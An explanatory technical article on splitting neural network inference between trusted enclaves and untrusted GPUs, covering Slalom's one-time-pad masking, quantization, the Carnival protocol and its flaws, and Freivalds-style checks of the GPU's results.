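# Partitioning neural network computation between enclaves and untrusted accelerators

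## Enclaves, accelerators and what each design protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates, so that neither the operating system nor the machine's administrators can read or change the code and data inside. An accelerator is a chip for bulk arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in the case of neural networks. Most TEEs are on ordinary CPUs, which run large networks slowly, and most GPUs have no such protection. Partitioning tries to combine some of the TEE's protection with some of the GPU's speed by running one part of a neural network inside the TEE and the rest on an untrusted accelerator. The idea took its present form in Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* (2018), a system that divided image classifiers between an Intel CPU and an untrusted Nvidia GPU. Later designs applied it to language models and to users'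 own devices.

### What a TEE isolates

The usual definition of a TEE comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. In a TEE, unauthorized parties cannot view or alter data while a program is using it, and they cannot alter the code. Unauthorized parties include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the administrators and the company that owns the hardware. The main threat is the owner, which ordinary computer security trusts. The Consortium aims to make attacks uneconomic rather than impossible. It excludes invasive physical attacks on the chip, tampering at the factory and denial of service, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

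Intel introduced its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX protects part of a single program, and that part is called an enclave. According to *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016), the CPU reserves a region of memory and blocks all access to it from outside the enclave, including access by the operating system's kernel and by peripherals that read memory directly. A GPU is one such peripheral, so any data it processes must first leave the protected memory.

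That memory was small. CPUs in 2018 reserved 128 MB for SGX, and enclaves could use 96 MB of it, according to Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*. VGG16, a standard image classifier of the time, has 138 million weights, which take up about 550 MB. When an enclave exceeds the limit, the operating system has to move encrypted pages of memory in and out, which is slow. Servers no longer have this limit, and Intel lists up to 512 GB of enclave memory per socket for its Xeon 6 processors. But the limit shaped the early designs, which were built to keep weights out of the enclave.

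A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine, operating system included. AMD announced the first such technology, SEV, in 2016 and strengthened it as SEV-SNP in 2020; Intel followed with TDX in 2023. The practical difference from an enclave is large. An SGX developer must decide which variables belong inside and rewrite the program around that choice, and the program has to leave the enclave and re-enter it for every system call, a cost that *Arca* (2026), a design for confidential containers, seeks to avoid. A confidential VM runs existing software unchanged. In exchange, the user has to trust far more code, since a flaw anywhere in the guest operating system can now expose the data. (Security engineers call all the hardware and software that must work correctly the trusted computing base.)

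Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, judge that enclaves offer better security guarantees than confidential VMs, but that confidential VMs took over the cloud because they are easier to use. Intel announced in 2022 that it was dropping SGX from its chips for personal computers. Many phones have a different TEE, Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a single secure one. The word "enclave" comes from SGX, but researchers now use it for the trusted side of almost any split.

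### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a remote customer tell a real enclave from a program that imitates one. Without it, isolation would be of little use to them. While the operating system loads an SGX enclave, the CPU computes a cryptographic hash of the contents, a short value that changes if any byte changes. The customer sends a fresh random challenge, and the hardware signs the hash and the challenge with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer authenticates that key. The customer then compares the hash with the one expected for the program and sends no data if they differ.

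Costan and Devadas give the example of a service that processes medical images. Users upload encrypted images, which ordinary software stores, and give the decryption keys only to an enclave that has proved which code it contains. Secrets may go into the enclave only after this attestation, because the untrusted operating system loads the enclave's initial contents and can read them.

The same procedure can protect a model from a customer. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the IETF's reference document on attestation, describes a manufacturer who ships a device with an encrypted machine learning model and releases the key once the device's protected environment has attested itself.

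An attestation identifies code but does not guarantee its quality, so the signature is just as valid if the program has a flaw that leaks data. Another weak point is that the comparison requires somebody to know the right hash. *They don't care about this* (2026) studies whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software and get the same measurement.

The more important limit for partitioning is that a CPU's attestation covers nothing that happens on an ordinary GPU. Some GPUs, called confidential GPUs, now have their own isolation and attestation and can work with a confidential VM over an encrypted link. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, date the formal study of accelerator TEEs to 2018 and find that 41 of the 51 designs they surveyed appeared in 2022 or later. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, report that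 mature support is still largely limited to recent NVIDIA server chips. On other hardware, designers must assume that an attacker may read everything the enclave sends to the GPU and tamper with everything the GPU sends back.

### Where to cut a neural network

A year before *Slalom*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* how to split an AI system's code between a minimal part inside an enclave and a remainder outside it. They wanted to keep the enclave code small for security, since less code is easier to get right. They also had two practical reasons for the split. Enclaves offered no GPU processing, and cloud companies could charge much more for secure machines than for regular ones. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh took up the problem with speed as their main concern, and based their design on how a neural network's computing time is divided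 among its operations.

A network is a chain of layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a fixed matrix of weights *W* to give *y* = *xW*. The network then applies a simple non-linear function to each number in *y*, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The non-linear step takes little computation, but it is necessary. Without it, two linear layers in a row would compute *xW*₁*W*₂, and since *W*₁*W*₂ is also a matrix, they could do no more than one layer can.

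Almost all the arithmetic is in the multiplication. A layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs needs *m* × *n* multiplications but only *n* applications of the non-linear function. Convolutions, the layers that slide a small window across an image, are also linear. With a window of *k* × *k* pixels and *c* input channels, each output number takes *k*²*c* multiplications. For a 3 × 3 window and 256 channels, that is 2,304 multiplications, followed by a single comparison with zero. When Tramèr and Boneh ran VGG16 on one CPU thread, non-linear functions took up about 1.5% of the computation.

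GPUs are very good at linear layers, which account for the other 98.5%. MobileNet, a small network for phones, classified 16 images a second inside Tramèr and Boneh's enclave and 900 a second on their GPU. The natural split is therefore to run the linear layers on the GPU and keep the non-linear functions in the enclave. Linear layers also have a useful property that non-linear functions lack: the output for *x* + *r* is the output for *x* plus the output for *r*. An enclave can therefore hide an input by adding random values to it, let the GPU apply the layer to the sum, and subtract the effect of the random values afterwards.

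### Three goals and two settings

The protection a partitioning scheme should provide depends on who might attack it. Tramèr and Boneh define three goals, and a scheme can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

Input privacy means that the party running the hardware learns nothing about the user's data. Formally, for any two inputs, such as a photograph of a tumour and a photograph of a cat, no feasible computation on the information available to the server can determine which one the user sent.

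Integrity means that the user has only a very small probability of accepting a wrong answer. The server can still refuse to answer, or answer wrongly and get caught. Integrity is separate from privacy, because a GPU that sees only random-looking numbers can still return wrong products. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, point to attackers who subtly alter a computation to bypass a model's safety filters or force a particular misclassification.

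Secrecy of the weights means that the party running the hardware learns nothing about the model beyond such things as its approximate size. The guarantee is weaker against a user who sends queries, because every answer reveals a little about the model, so it can only ensure that the user learns no more than the answers reveal.

Running the entire network inside an enclave achieves all three goals but is slow. A design that splits the network between an enclave and an accelerator has to secure each goal separately, and *Slalom* does not attempt the third. Its GPU receives the weights unencrypted, which is a defect in some settings but not in others.

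In the cloud setting, a company runs its own model on its own machines and a user sends in data. The company already knows the weights, so hiding them from its GPUs would be pointless. *SpliTEE* (2026), a scheme for language models, uses this setting. Its attacker is the service provider, who knows the model and tries to reconstruct the user's prompt from whatever reaches the GPU. The provider is "honest but curious", meaning it follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can. The attacker in *Slalom* is stronger because it may also return false results.

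When a company deploys a valuable model on a phone, a car or a customer's server, the roles are reversed and the customer is the potential attacker. Saini and colleagues assume that this attacker can read and modify all traffic between the TEE and the GPU, and knows the model's architecture and every detail of the protocol except the secret keys. Input privacy is no longer a goal, because the attacker supplied the input. Some on-device schemes still mask intermediate values, but they do so to protect the secret rearrangement of the weights.

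| Goal | Cloud: the provider controls the hardware | Device: the user controls the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The main goal | Not at stake; the user already has the input |
| Integrity of the result | Needed if the provider, or an intruder, might tamper | Needed where tampering could defeat safety filters or harm the provider's reputation |
| Secrecy of the weights | Not at stake if the provider owns the model | The main goal |

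A hospital running its own model on rented cloud machines would want to hide both the weights and the patients' data from the operator. Tramèr and Boneh's definitions allow for a customer who owns the model, but *Slalom* does not keep that customer's weights secret.

### The assumption that the TEE holds

Nearly all these designs assume that the TEE itself is secure. Saini and colleagues treat it as a secure black box, and *Slalom*'s guarantee to a remote user holds if the TEE behaves like a trusted third party. This is a strong assumption. *TENNOR* (2026), which presents a system for running networks without revealing patterns of memory access, notes that TEEs do not defend against most classes of side-channel attack. In such an attack, the attacker infers protected data from something that varies with it, such as running time, power use or the sequence of memory addresses that the program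 accesses.

Tramèr and Boneh set side-channel attacks aside because a standard neural network performs the same operations in the same order whatever the input, so its timing and memory accesses reveal little about that input. This is a fair answer to attacks that observe these patterns, but it does not cover attacks on speculative execution, which expose protected data by exploiting instructions the processor runs early on a guess. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that these attacks had proved damaging to SGX. Costan and Devadas had gone further in 2016, concluding that no security-conscious developer could in good conscience rely on SGX for remote computation.

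A broken TEE would compromise both partitioning and the simpler plan of running everything inside the TEE. Partitioning also adds the risks of its own protocol. A smaller program in the enclave may contain fewer bugs, as Stoica and colleagues hoped, but a faulty masking scheme can leak secrets even if the TEE works perfectly.

### Whole numbers and remainders

Masking schemes begin with quantization, the conversion of real numbers to integers. They need it because neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds at every step, and because nobody can draw a random real number with all values equally likely. Tramèr and Boneh multiply each weight and input by 2⁸, or 256, and round, so 0.7314 becomes 187.

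The sums and products are then computed modulo a prime *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Suppose that *p* is 11, the secret is 7 and the random mask is 9. The sum is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5. An observer who sees the 5 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets would produce a 5 under exactly one mask, and all the masks are equally likely. The enclave knows the mask, so it subtracts 9 from 5 to get −4, then adds 11 to recover the 7 exactly. A prime modulus also allows division by any number except zero, and the standard proof behind randomized checks of the GPU's answers uses that fact.

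The prime has to be larger than any value the network computes, or a result will wrap around and be wrong. It also has to be small enough for the hardware to handle quickly. Tramèr and Boneh chose 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million, because single-precision numbers can represent every integer up to that size exactly. The rounding reduced their image classifiers' accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

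## Hiding the inputs of linear layers with random masks

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh use the linearity of the layers to hide their inputs. The enclave adds a mask to each input and later removes the mask's contribution from the output, which takes one subtraction per number. This step is fast only because the enclave has already computed the mask's contribution. That earlier calculation is slow, and most later criticism of *Slalom* concerns it.

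### One layer, step by step

A linear layer has weights *W* and input *x*. The enclave and the GPU both have *W*, but only the enclave has *x*. All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*.

1. Before any input arrives, the enclave draws a mask *r*, a list of random numbers as long as *x*, and computes the unblinding factor *u* = *rW*.
2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds the mask and sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
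3. The GPU multiplies by the weights and returns (*x* + *r*)*W*.
4. The enclave subtracts *u*. Since (*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*, this leaves *xW*, the output that the layer would have given without a mask.
5. The enclave applies the non-linear function. The result is the input of the next layer, and the enclave returns to step 2 with a new mask that it has prepared for that layer.

For example, let *p* be 101, let the input be (3, 5), and let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). The correct output is (3·2 + 5·4, 3·1 + 5·3), or (26, 18).

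| Step | Where | Calculation | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw *r* | Enclave, in advance | | (60, 77) |
| Compute *u* = *rW* | Enclave, in advance | (60·2 + 77·4, 60·1 + 77·3) = (428, 291) | (24, 89) |
| Add the mask | Enclave | (3 + 60, 5 + 77) | (63, 82) |
| Multiply by *W* | GPU | (63·2 + 82·4, 63·1 + 82·3) = (454, 309) | (50, 6) |
| Subtract *u* | Enclave | (50 − 24, 6 − 89) = (26, −83) | (26, 18) |

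The intermediate sums exceed 101 several times, but this doesn't affect the result. Taking remainders between additions and multiplications doesn't change the final remainder, so only the final answer has to fit within the range.

The enclave computes the non-linear step itself because subtraction can't undo a mask after that step. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the secret is −3 and the mask is 10. The GPU would apply the function to −3 + 10 and get 7. Subtracting the function's value for the mask alone, which is 10, gives −3, but the right answer is 0.

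The protocol also works with other common features of networks. Some layers add a constant *b* to their output, and subtracting *rW* from (*x* + *r*)*W* + *b* leaves *xW* + *b*, as *SpliTEE* notes for one family of language models. In ResNet, a family of image classifiers whose layers branch and rejoin, the enclave runs the protocol on each branch and adds the results itself.

### Why the GPU learns nothing about the input

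The argument for masking one number modulo a prime also applies to lists of numbers. In the example, the GPU receives (63, 82). Each of the 10,201 possible inputs produces that message under exactly one mask, and all masks are equally likely, so the message gives no information about which input was used. For the input (90, 12), for instance, the mask would be (74, 70). The GPU's answer, (50, 6), gives it no further information about the input, because it computed that answer from the message and weights it already had.

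Cryptographers call this masking a one-time pad. According to *TEESlice* (2024), a design for protecting model weights, for such encryption to be unbreakable, the pad must be as long as the data and must never be reused.

One image passing through VGG16 requires a pad of 9.1 million random numbers, one for every input to every linear layer. *Slalom* therefore uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short secret seed into a long sequence that looks random. This weakens the guarantee in principle. Short seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible masks, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed and see which ones give a plausible input. The guarantee is called computational because no feasible attack of this kind exists against a good generator.

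Tramèr and Boneh prove privacy by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one that uses truly random masks. In the imaginary protocol, the GPU's messages follow the same distribution for every input, so even unlimited computing power would not help to tell two inputs apart. The real protocol differs only in that its masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone who could distinguish two users' inputs in it could also distinguish the generator's output from true randomness. If the generator is secure, the chance of doing this is negligible, which means it shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter (roughly, the length of the seed).

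The theorem holds even if the GPU deliberately returns wrong products. The enclave's next layer then starts from a wrong value, but the enclave still covers that value with a fresh mask before sending it out, so wrong products can corrupt the result without revealing the input.

A remote user gets the same protection by checking the enclave's attestation and then sending the input to the enclave over an encrypted channel, so the company operating the server relays only ciphertext. The enclave returns the answer over the same channel, along with a cryptographic commitment that fixes which model it used without disclosing the model.

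### Why floating-point numbers give no such proof

Neural networks normally run on floating-point numbers, but masking these directly can leak information about the input. No mask can be uniform over all the real numbers, so any practical mask has a limited range or favours some values over others. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 10 and the mask is a random real number between 0 and 100. If the GPU receives 104, the input must have been at least 4. Arithmetic modulo a prime avoids this problem because a sum that passes the top of the range wraps around to the bottom.

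A much larger mask would make revealing sums rare, but it would also destroy the answer, because floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. Between about 8.4 million and 16.8 million, single precision can represent only whole numbers. Adding a mask of 10,000,000 to 0.7314 therefore gives 10,000,001, and subtracting the mask leaves 1 instead of 0.7314.

*SpliTEE* bounds this error for a whole layer and finds that it grows with the size of the mask. The system still uses floating-point numbers, and it adds noise calibrated to differential privacy, a statistical limit on what an observer can infer. *Slalom* instead converts everything to integers, so the masks cancel exactly and all the inaccuracy comes from the conversion.

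### Slalom's quantization

*Slalom* keeps 8 fractional bits in every input and weight. The product of two such numbers is scaled by 2¹⁶, so after each linear layer the enclave divides by 2⁸ and rounds again. Any constants the layer adds must already be scaled by 2¹⁶.

The prime, 2²⁴ − 3, limits the layer's output. If half of the range represents negative numbers, the largest output that fits is about 8.4 million, or 128 before scaling. The masking protocol would not detect a larger value, but Tramèr and Boneh report that all the values in their image classifiers stayed within bounds.

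Most inputs are small before masking, but a typical masked input is in the millions, and multiplying it by even a modest weight can give a number too large for single precision to hold exactly. (A weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 13, and 13 times 16 million is over 200 million.) The GPU therefore has to use double precision, which is exact for integers up to 2⁵³. Tramèr and Boneh count this among the overheads of privacy.

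The rounding in quantization caused only a small loss of accuracy for an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. VGG16's top prediction was correct for 71.0% of images before quantization and 70.6% after it. MobileNet's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.5%, and that of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.9% to 76.4%.

Language models are more sensitive to rounding, at least by a strict measure. *SpliTEE* applied *Slalom*'s masking and 8-bit conversion, with a somewhat smaller prime, to Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B. The model answered 100 prompts with 200 tokens each, always choosing the most likely next token. None of the answers was identical to the unmodified model's, and only 20% of the tokens agreed. The masks cancel perfectly, so the differences come from rounding, which sometimes changes which of two closely ranked tokens comes first. Every later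 token then follows from a different text. The answers still had much the same meaning, scoring 93% on an automatic measure of semantic similarity. Tramèr and Boneh had deliberately used a simple conversion and mentioned that better ones existed, so the result is stronger evidence against their parameters than against masking in general.

### What the masks leave exposed

The GPU still has access to the weights *W*, which cannot be masked efficiently in the same way. If the enclave sent *W* + *M* instead of *W*, the GPU's output would contain the extra term *xM*, which depends on the live input *x*. The enclave could not compute that term in advance, and computing it at run time would take as many multiplications as the layer itself.

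The enclave must also use each mask only once. Suppose it used (60, 77) for the input (3, 5) and again for (4, 9). The GPU would receive (63, 82) and (64, 86), and could subtract one from the other to get (1, 4), the difference between the two inputs. If the inputs were photographs, this difference could reveal the outline of whatever had moved. Reusing masks is tempting because making fresh ones takes a lot of computation, but Saini and colleagues broke a design that made its masks by combining those in a small stored set.

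### The cost of preparing the masks

For a layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs, computing *xW* takes *m* × *n* multiplications. Computing *rW* takes just as many, since *r* is as long as *x*. The enclave must compute *rW* itself, because giving the job to the GPU would reveal the mask. Masking therefore saves the enclave no multiplications compared with computing *xW* directly. *Slalom* moves the work to an offline phase, before the input arrives, but does not reduce it.

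This can still be worthwhile for a service whose requests come at irregular intervals but need quick answers, which is the case Tramèr and Boneh have in mind. A clinic that classifies scans during the day, for example, could prepare its masks overnight. The advantage disappears when requests are constant. Suppose an enclave needs one second to run VGG16 on its own. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests the masked version ran 13 times as fast, so the online phase would take about 0.08 seconds. But preparing the mask for that image takes the enclave up to a second beforehand, perhaps less if it prepares many masks together and so loads each weight matrix only once. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), conclude that the two phases together take longer than running the network in the enclave. They add that a busy service can run out of masks and then has to stop to make more,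 and that the GPU sits idle while the enclave prepares them.

*Slalom*'s published speeds cover only the online phase, so they do not include the offline cost. Bruhns and colleagues examined the source code and found that it computes the unblinding factors outside the enclave, with a comment that this is "obviously insecure" and was done for simplicity. Tramèr and Boneh also say that they ran their ResNet tests without properly constructed unblinding factors. These shortcuts do not affect the proof, and the online timings remain meaningful.

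Saini and colleagues measured the delay when an enclave prepares each mask as it is needed, using Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and a protocol that masks the input of one matrix in each layer. That matrix has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, so each fresh mask requires 58.7 million multiplications, which take the enclave more than 70 milliseconds. With 32 layers, the delay exceeds two seconds for every token. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the user waited 187 seconds for the first word of the answer, compared with 3.61 seconds when the enclave recombined stored masks (the insecure shortcut). Their enclave code used a single thread. A better program would narrow the gap but would still have to do the same multiplications.

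Preparing masks in advance also works only if the weights stay fixed. During training, the weights change after every batch, which makes every stored unblinding factor useless. *DarKnight* (2020) avoids this problem by masking several inputs together.

### Storing the unblinding factors

The masks need no storage, because the enclave can regenerate them from the seed. The unblinding factors do need storage, because regenerating them would mean repeating the multiplication. For VGG16, they contain 13.6 million numbers per image, one for each output of each linear layer. At four bytes each, these numbers take up about 54 MB, more than half of the 96 MB that an enclave could use in 2018. A thousand images would need 54 GB.

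*Slalom* therefore has the enclave encrypt the factors and then stores them outside it, in ordinary memory or on disk. The encryption is essential because a GPU that knew a factor could recover the input. In the worked example, it could subtract the factor (24, 89) from its own answer to get (26, 18), and then solve two equations to find the input (3, 5). The enclave also adds an authentication code to each factor so that it can detect whether the host has altered one.

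In the online phase, the enclave has to spend time fetching and decrypting a factor after every linear layer. *DarKnight* describes this as a significant overhead, and Tramèr and Boneh say that it requires either plenty of memory or a fast disk. Adding and removing the masks also takes time. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) timed *Slalom*'s masking at about 4 milliseconds for every 6 MB. One VGG16 image produces roughly 47 MB of intermediate values, so a single pass over them takes about 31 milliseconds.

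### Masks built from public vectors

Bruhns and colleagues try to move the compute-heavy multiplication to the GPU without revealing the masks. In their protocol, Carnival, the GPU generates *n* random vectors and multiplies each by *W*. The vectors and products are all public. The enclave then chooses a secret subset of the vectors, adds them up to make a mask, and adds up the corresponding products to get the unblinding factor. Because the layer is linear, the sum of these products equals *W* times the mask, so the enclave never has to multiply by *W*.

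In the earlier example, suppose the public vectors are (10, 20), (50, 57) and (33, 8). The GPU computes their products with *W* modulo 101, which are (100, 70), (25, 19) and (98, 57). If the enclave secretly picks the first two vectors, the mask is (60, 77), as before, and the unblinding factor is (100 + 25, 70 + 19), or (24, 89) modulo 101. The online phase is the same as in *Slalom*.

With three public vectors there are only eight subsets, so an attacker could try them all. With several hundred, there are far too many to try, and the enclave can keep drawing new subsets from the same public set. Bruhns and colleagues estimate that *n* vectors are enough for about 2^(*n*/2) masks before a subset is likely to repeat. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *Slalom* needs 16.8 million multiplications per mask. With 453 public vectors, the enclave would add about half of them on average,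 which takes about 1.9 million additions. They also suggest that a small device could use its own program code, rather than the GPU, as a source of public vectors.

If the GPU supplies the vectors, it could send all zeros, which would make a mask that hides nothing. Bruhns and colleagues have the enclave regenerate some of the vectors and compare them with the GPU's. This catches widespread cheating, but checking 45 of 453 vectors would miss a single false one nine times out of ten. They use a randomized check for the products.

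The security proof relies on the subset sum problem, which is to find which numbers in a list were added to give a known total. Bruhns and colleagues prove that Carnival hides the input if subset sum over a finite field is one-way, meaning that the total is easy to compute but no efficient method can find a subset that gives that total. They use a 1996 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor, which states that under certain conditions a one-way subset sum also produces totals that look random. They chose *n* so that the fastest known attack, whose running time grows as 2^(0.283*n*), would take at least 2¹²⁸ steps, a common standard of security. This requires *n* to be at least 453.

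That figure does not carry over to the protocol. The attack concerns sums of single numbers in a field of about 2^*n* elements, whereas Carnival adds up long vectors of small numbers, which give the attacker many more equations. In an extreme case, there is one public vector, (10, 20), and the input has two numbers. Twice the first number minus the second is zero for the public vector, so adding the vector to an input leaves that quantity unchanged. It is 1 for both the input (3, 5) and the masked input (13, 25). The GPU can therefore compute this quantity for the input without knowing whether the enclave used the vector.

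The same thing happens whenever the input is longer than the number of public vectors. Saini and colleagues point out that, for stored masks in general, sums of *K* vectors, even of random subsets, always lie in the *K*-dimensional space that those vectors span. In their attack the vectors are secret, so the attacker has to work out the space first, whereas Carnival's vectors are public. The shortest input to any linear layer of VGG16 has 4,096 numbers, so with 453 public vectors the GPU could compute at least 3,643 independent combinations of the input that the mask does not affect. The theorem is valid, but its assumption fails for such layers because anyone who has a mask can find the subset by solving linear equations.

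The reported speedup is also an estimate, because Bruhns and colleagues timed matrix multiplication rather than the protocol itself. They compared an SGX enclave running 128 threads with an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and found the GPU between 1,000 and 5,000 times as fast. Dividing those ratios by 453 gave them a speedup of 2.2 to 11 for preparing masks. The calculation leaves out the time needed to bring the public vectors and their products into the enclave. For VGG16, these would take up about 41 GB at four bytes per number. Using enough vectors to cover the longer inputs would increase both the storage and the number of additions. With 4,096 vectors, the same formula would show a gain only if the GPU were more than 4,096 times as fast as the enclave.

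## Checking the accelerator's results with Freivalds' algorithm

Masking does not stop the GPU from returning a wrong product. The enclave could recompute the product to make sure, but then it would have no use for the GPU. *Slalom* relies instead on a randomized test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, which catches a wrong matrix product with high probability and takes far less work than the multiplication. (Soter and TSQP, two designs that disguise the model's weights, use test inputs whose answers the enclave already knows.)

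### Freivalds' test

Suppose the GPU receives two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* that should equal *AB*. The enclave draws a vector *s* of *n* random numbers, each chosen uniformly from a set *S*, and compares *Cs* with *A*(*Bs*). A correct *C* always passes. Freivalds' lemma states that a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of values in *S*.

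To prove this bound, let *D* = *C* − *AB*, so that *C* passes only if every entry of *Ds* is zero. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one non-zero entry *d*. The entry of *Ds* for that row is *d* times one of the random numbers, *t*, plus a sum that does not involve *t*. Whatever that sum is, the entry is zero for only one value of *t*, which is minus the sum divided by *d*. Working modulo a prime ensures that this division is possible. The enclave chose *t* from |*S*| equally likely values, so the probability that it chose that one is at most 1/|*S*|.

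The test takes less computation than recomputing *AB* because it computes *Bs* first and then *A*(*Bs*), which takes only two matrix-vector products. Computing *Cs* takes a third. Each product needs *n*² multiplications, so the test needs 3*n*², while the standard method for computing *AB* needs *n*³. For *n* = 2,048, the test needs 12.6 million multiplications and the standard method needs 8.6 billion.

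Freivalds' original version used only random zeros and ones, so a wrong product could pass half the time, and the verifier had to repeat the test to gain confidence. The randomness is still essential, because an attacker who knows a fixed checksum can always construct an error that passes it. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) compares Freivalds' algorithm with an older method that checks the sums of rows and columns. In its example, the correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps the columns to give (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row sums are still 11 and 13 and both column sums are still 12, so the older method misses the fault.

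### The preprocessed check

The test saves work when checking a product of two large matrices, but an enclave handling a single request often has just one vector *x* to multiply by *W*. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick*, a system for outsourcing language models to an untrusted server, that the test then saves nothing, because multiplying the weights by a random vector takes as much computation as finding the answer. An enclave could spread this work over a batch of inputs, but in Tramèr and Boneh's tests SGX had too little memory to do so except on small layers.

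*Slalom* does the expensive part in advance. The weights are fixed, so before any input arrives the enclave can draw a secret *s*, as long as the layer's output, and compute *Ws*. When the GPU has answered and the enclave has removed the mask to get *y*, it checks whether

*y* · *s* = *x* · (*Ws*),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If *y* really is *xW*, both sides equal *xWs*. If it is not, the argument behind the lemma applies to the difference *y* − *xW*, and the false answer passes with probability at most 1/|*S*|. The check takes one multiplication for each number in *x* and *y*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

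In the earlier example, the input was (3, 5), *W* had the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the correct output modulo 101 was (26, 18). Let *s* be (7, 10). Then *Ws* is (2·7 + 1·10, 4·7 + 3·10), or (24, 58). For the correct output, the left side is 26·7 + 18·10 = 362 and the right side is 3·24 + 5·58 = 362, and both leave a remainder of 59. If the GPU's answer leads to (26, 19) instead, the left side is 372, which leaves 69 instead of 59, so the enclave rejects the answer.

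*Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication* (Dumas and Zucca, 2017) already describes the same private check as well known, with one random projection of the matrix serving for any number of vectors. Tramèr and Boneh's contribution was to put the check in an enclave, where the verifier can keep *s* secret on a machine that the attacker controls.

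The check also reduces the memory that the enclave needs. Once the enclave has *Ws*, it no longer needs *W*, and it can use the same *s* for every layer. It then stores roughly one number for each input to each linear layer. VGG16 has 9.1 million such inputs, so memory use falls from 550 MB to 36 MB, small enough for an SGX enclave of 2018. Running the check twice requires two sets of numbers, about 73 MB by the same count, which still fits.

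Most of this saving comes from VGG16's last three layers, whose very large matrices hold 124 million of the network's 138 million weights. Other networks save less. For a 50-layer ResNet, the check stores 10 million numbers instead of 25.5 million. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights and 5.5 million layer inputs, so its check takes up more space than its weights.

The enclave computes *Ws* only once for each model, whereas it needs new unblinding factors for every image.

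### Reusing the secret vector

The lemma assumes that the attacker chooses the error without knowing *s*. An attacker who knew *s* could pass the check with any error whose dot product with *s* is zero. For example, if *s* is (7, 10), adding (10, −7) to the answer changes the left side by 10·7 − 7·10 = 0, so the false output (36, 11) would also give 59 and pass.

Reusing *s* does little harm as long as it stays inside the enclave, because the GPU receives nothing that depends on *s* and the attacker learns only whether each answer passed. Tramèr and Boneh show that over *n* checks with the same *s*, the chance that any false answer passes is at most *n* times the chance that a single one does. If one did pass, though, the attacker would know an error that the check misses and could use it again.

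Merbaum and colleagues criticize the reusable secret because it leaks over repeated queries, but the leak is slow. From a rejection, the attacker learns only that one particular error does not cancel. With *Slalom*'s settings, a false answer gets through about once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, which would take about 35 years at a thousand attempts a second. An enclave can also refuse to continue after a failure. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies this rule to a related test, in which trusted modules check values from untrusted GPUs. After one failure, the modules never use the same secrets again.

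In the same design, the GPU writes its answers to memory that the host can also change. An attacker could therefore supply a correct answer for the check and replace it before the enclave uses it. To prevent this, the trusted module first copies the answer into protected memory, then checks and uses only that copy.

*Maverick* avoids a long-lived secret. Recomputing a few randomly chosen numbers of the output would usually miss a single wrong number among thousands, so Merbaum and colleagues apply an error-correcting code, which turns the output into a longer list in which one wrong number changes a large share of the entries. A small random sample is then very likely to include a changed entry. The client draws a new sample each time, and the encoded weights can be public because anyone can verify them. However, the encoded matrix is at least as large as the original, so the scheme loses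 *Slalom*'s compression, and *Maverick* calls the amount of data the client has to store a key bottleneck.

### The chance of fooling the enclave

*Slalom* draws the numbers in *s* from the integers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. This gives slightly more than 2²⁰ possible values, so a false answer passes one test with probability at most about one in a million. The enclave runs two independent tests on each layer, which lowers the probability to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion (40 bits of statistical soundness). For a network with 50 layers, the probability that a false answer passes in any layer is at most 50/2⁴⁰, about one in 22 billion. More computing power would help the attacker only if it could break the pseudorandom generator that produced *s*.

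One test could not reach 40 bits, since there are only about 2²⁴ numbers modulo *Slalom*'s prime. The exact range of the random numbers matters for speed. A number below 2²⁴ times one of at most 2¹⁹ gives a product below 2⁴³, and double precision represents integers exactly up to 2⁵³, so the enclave can add 2¹⁰ (1,024) products before it has to take a remainder. Tramèr and Boneh found that running more tests over a smaller range was not worthwhile, because the additional multiplications took more time than the remainders they saved.

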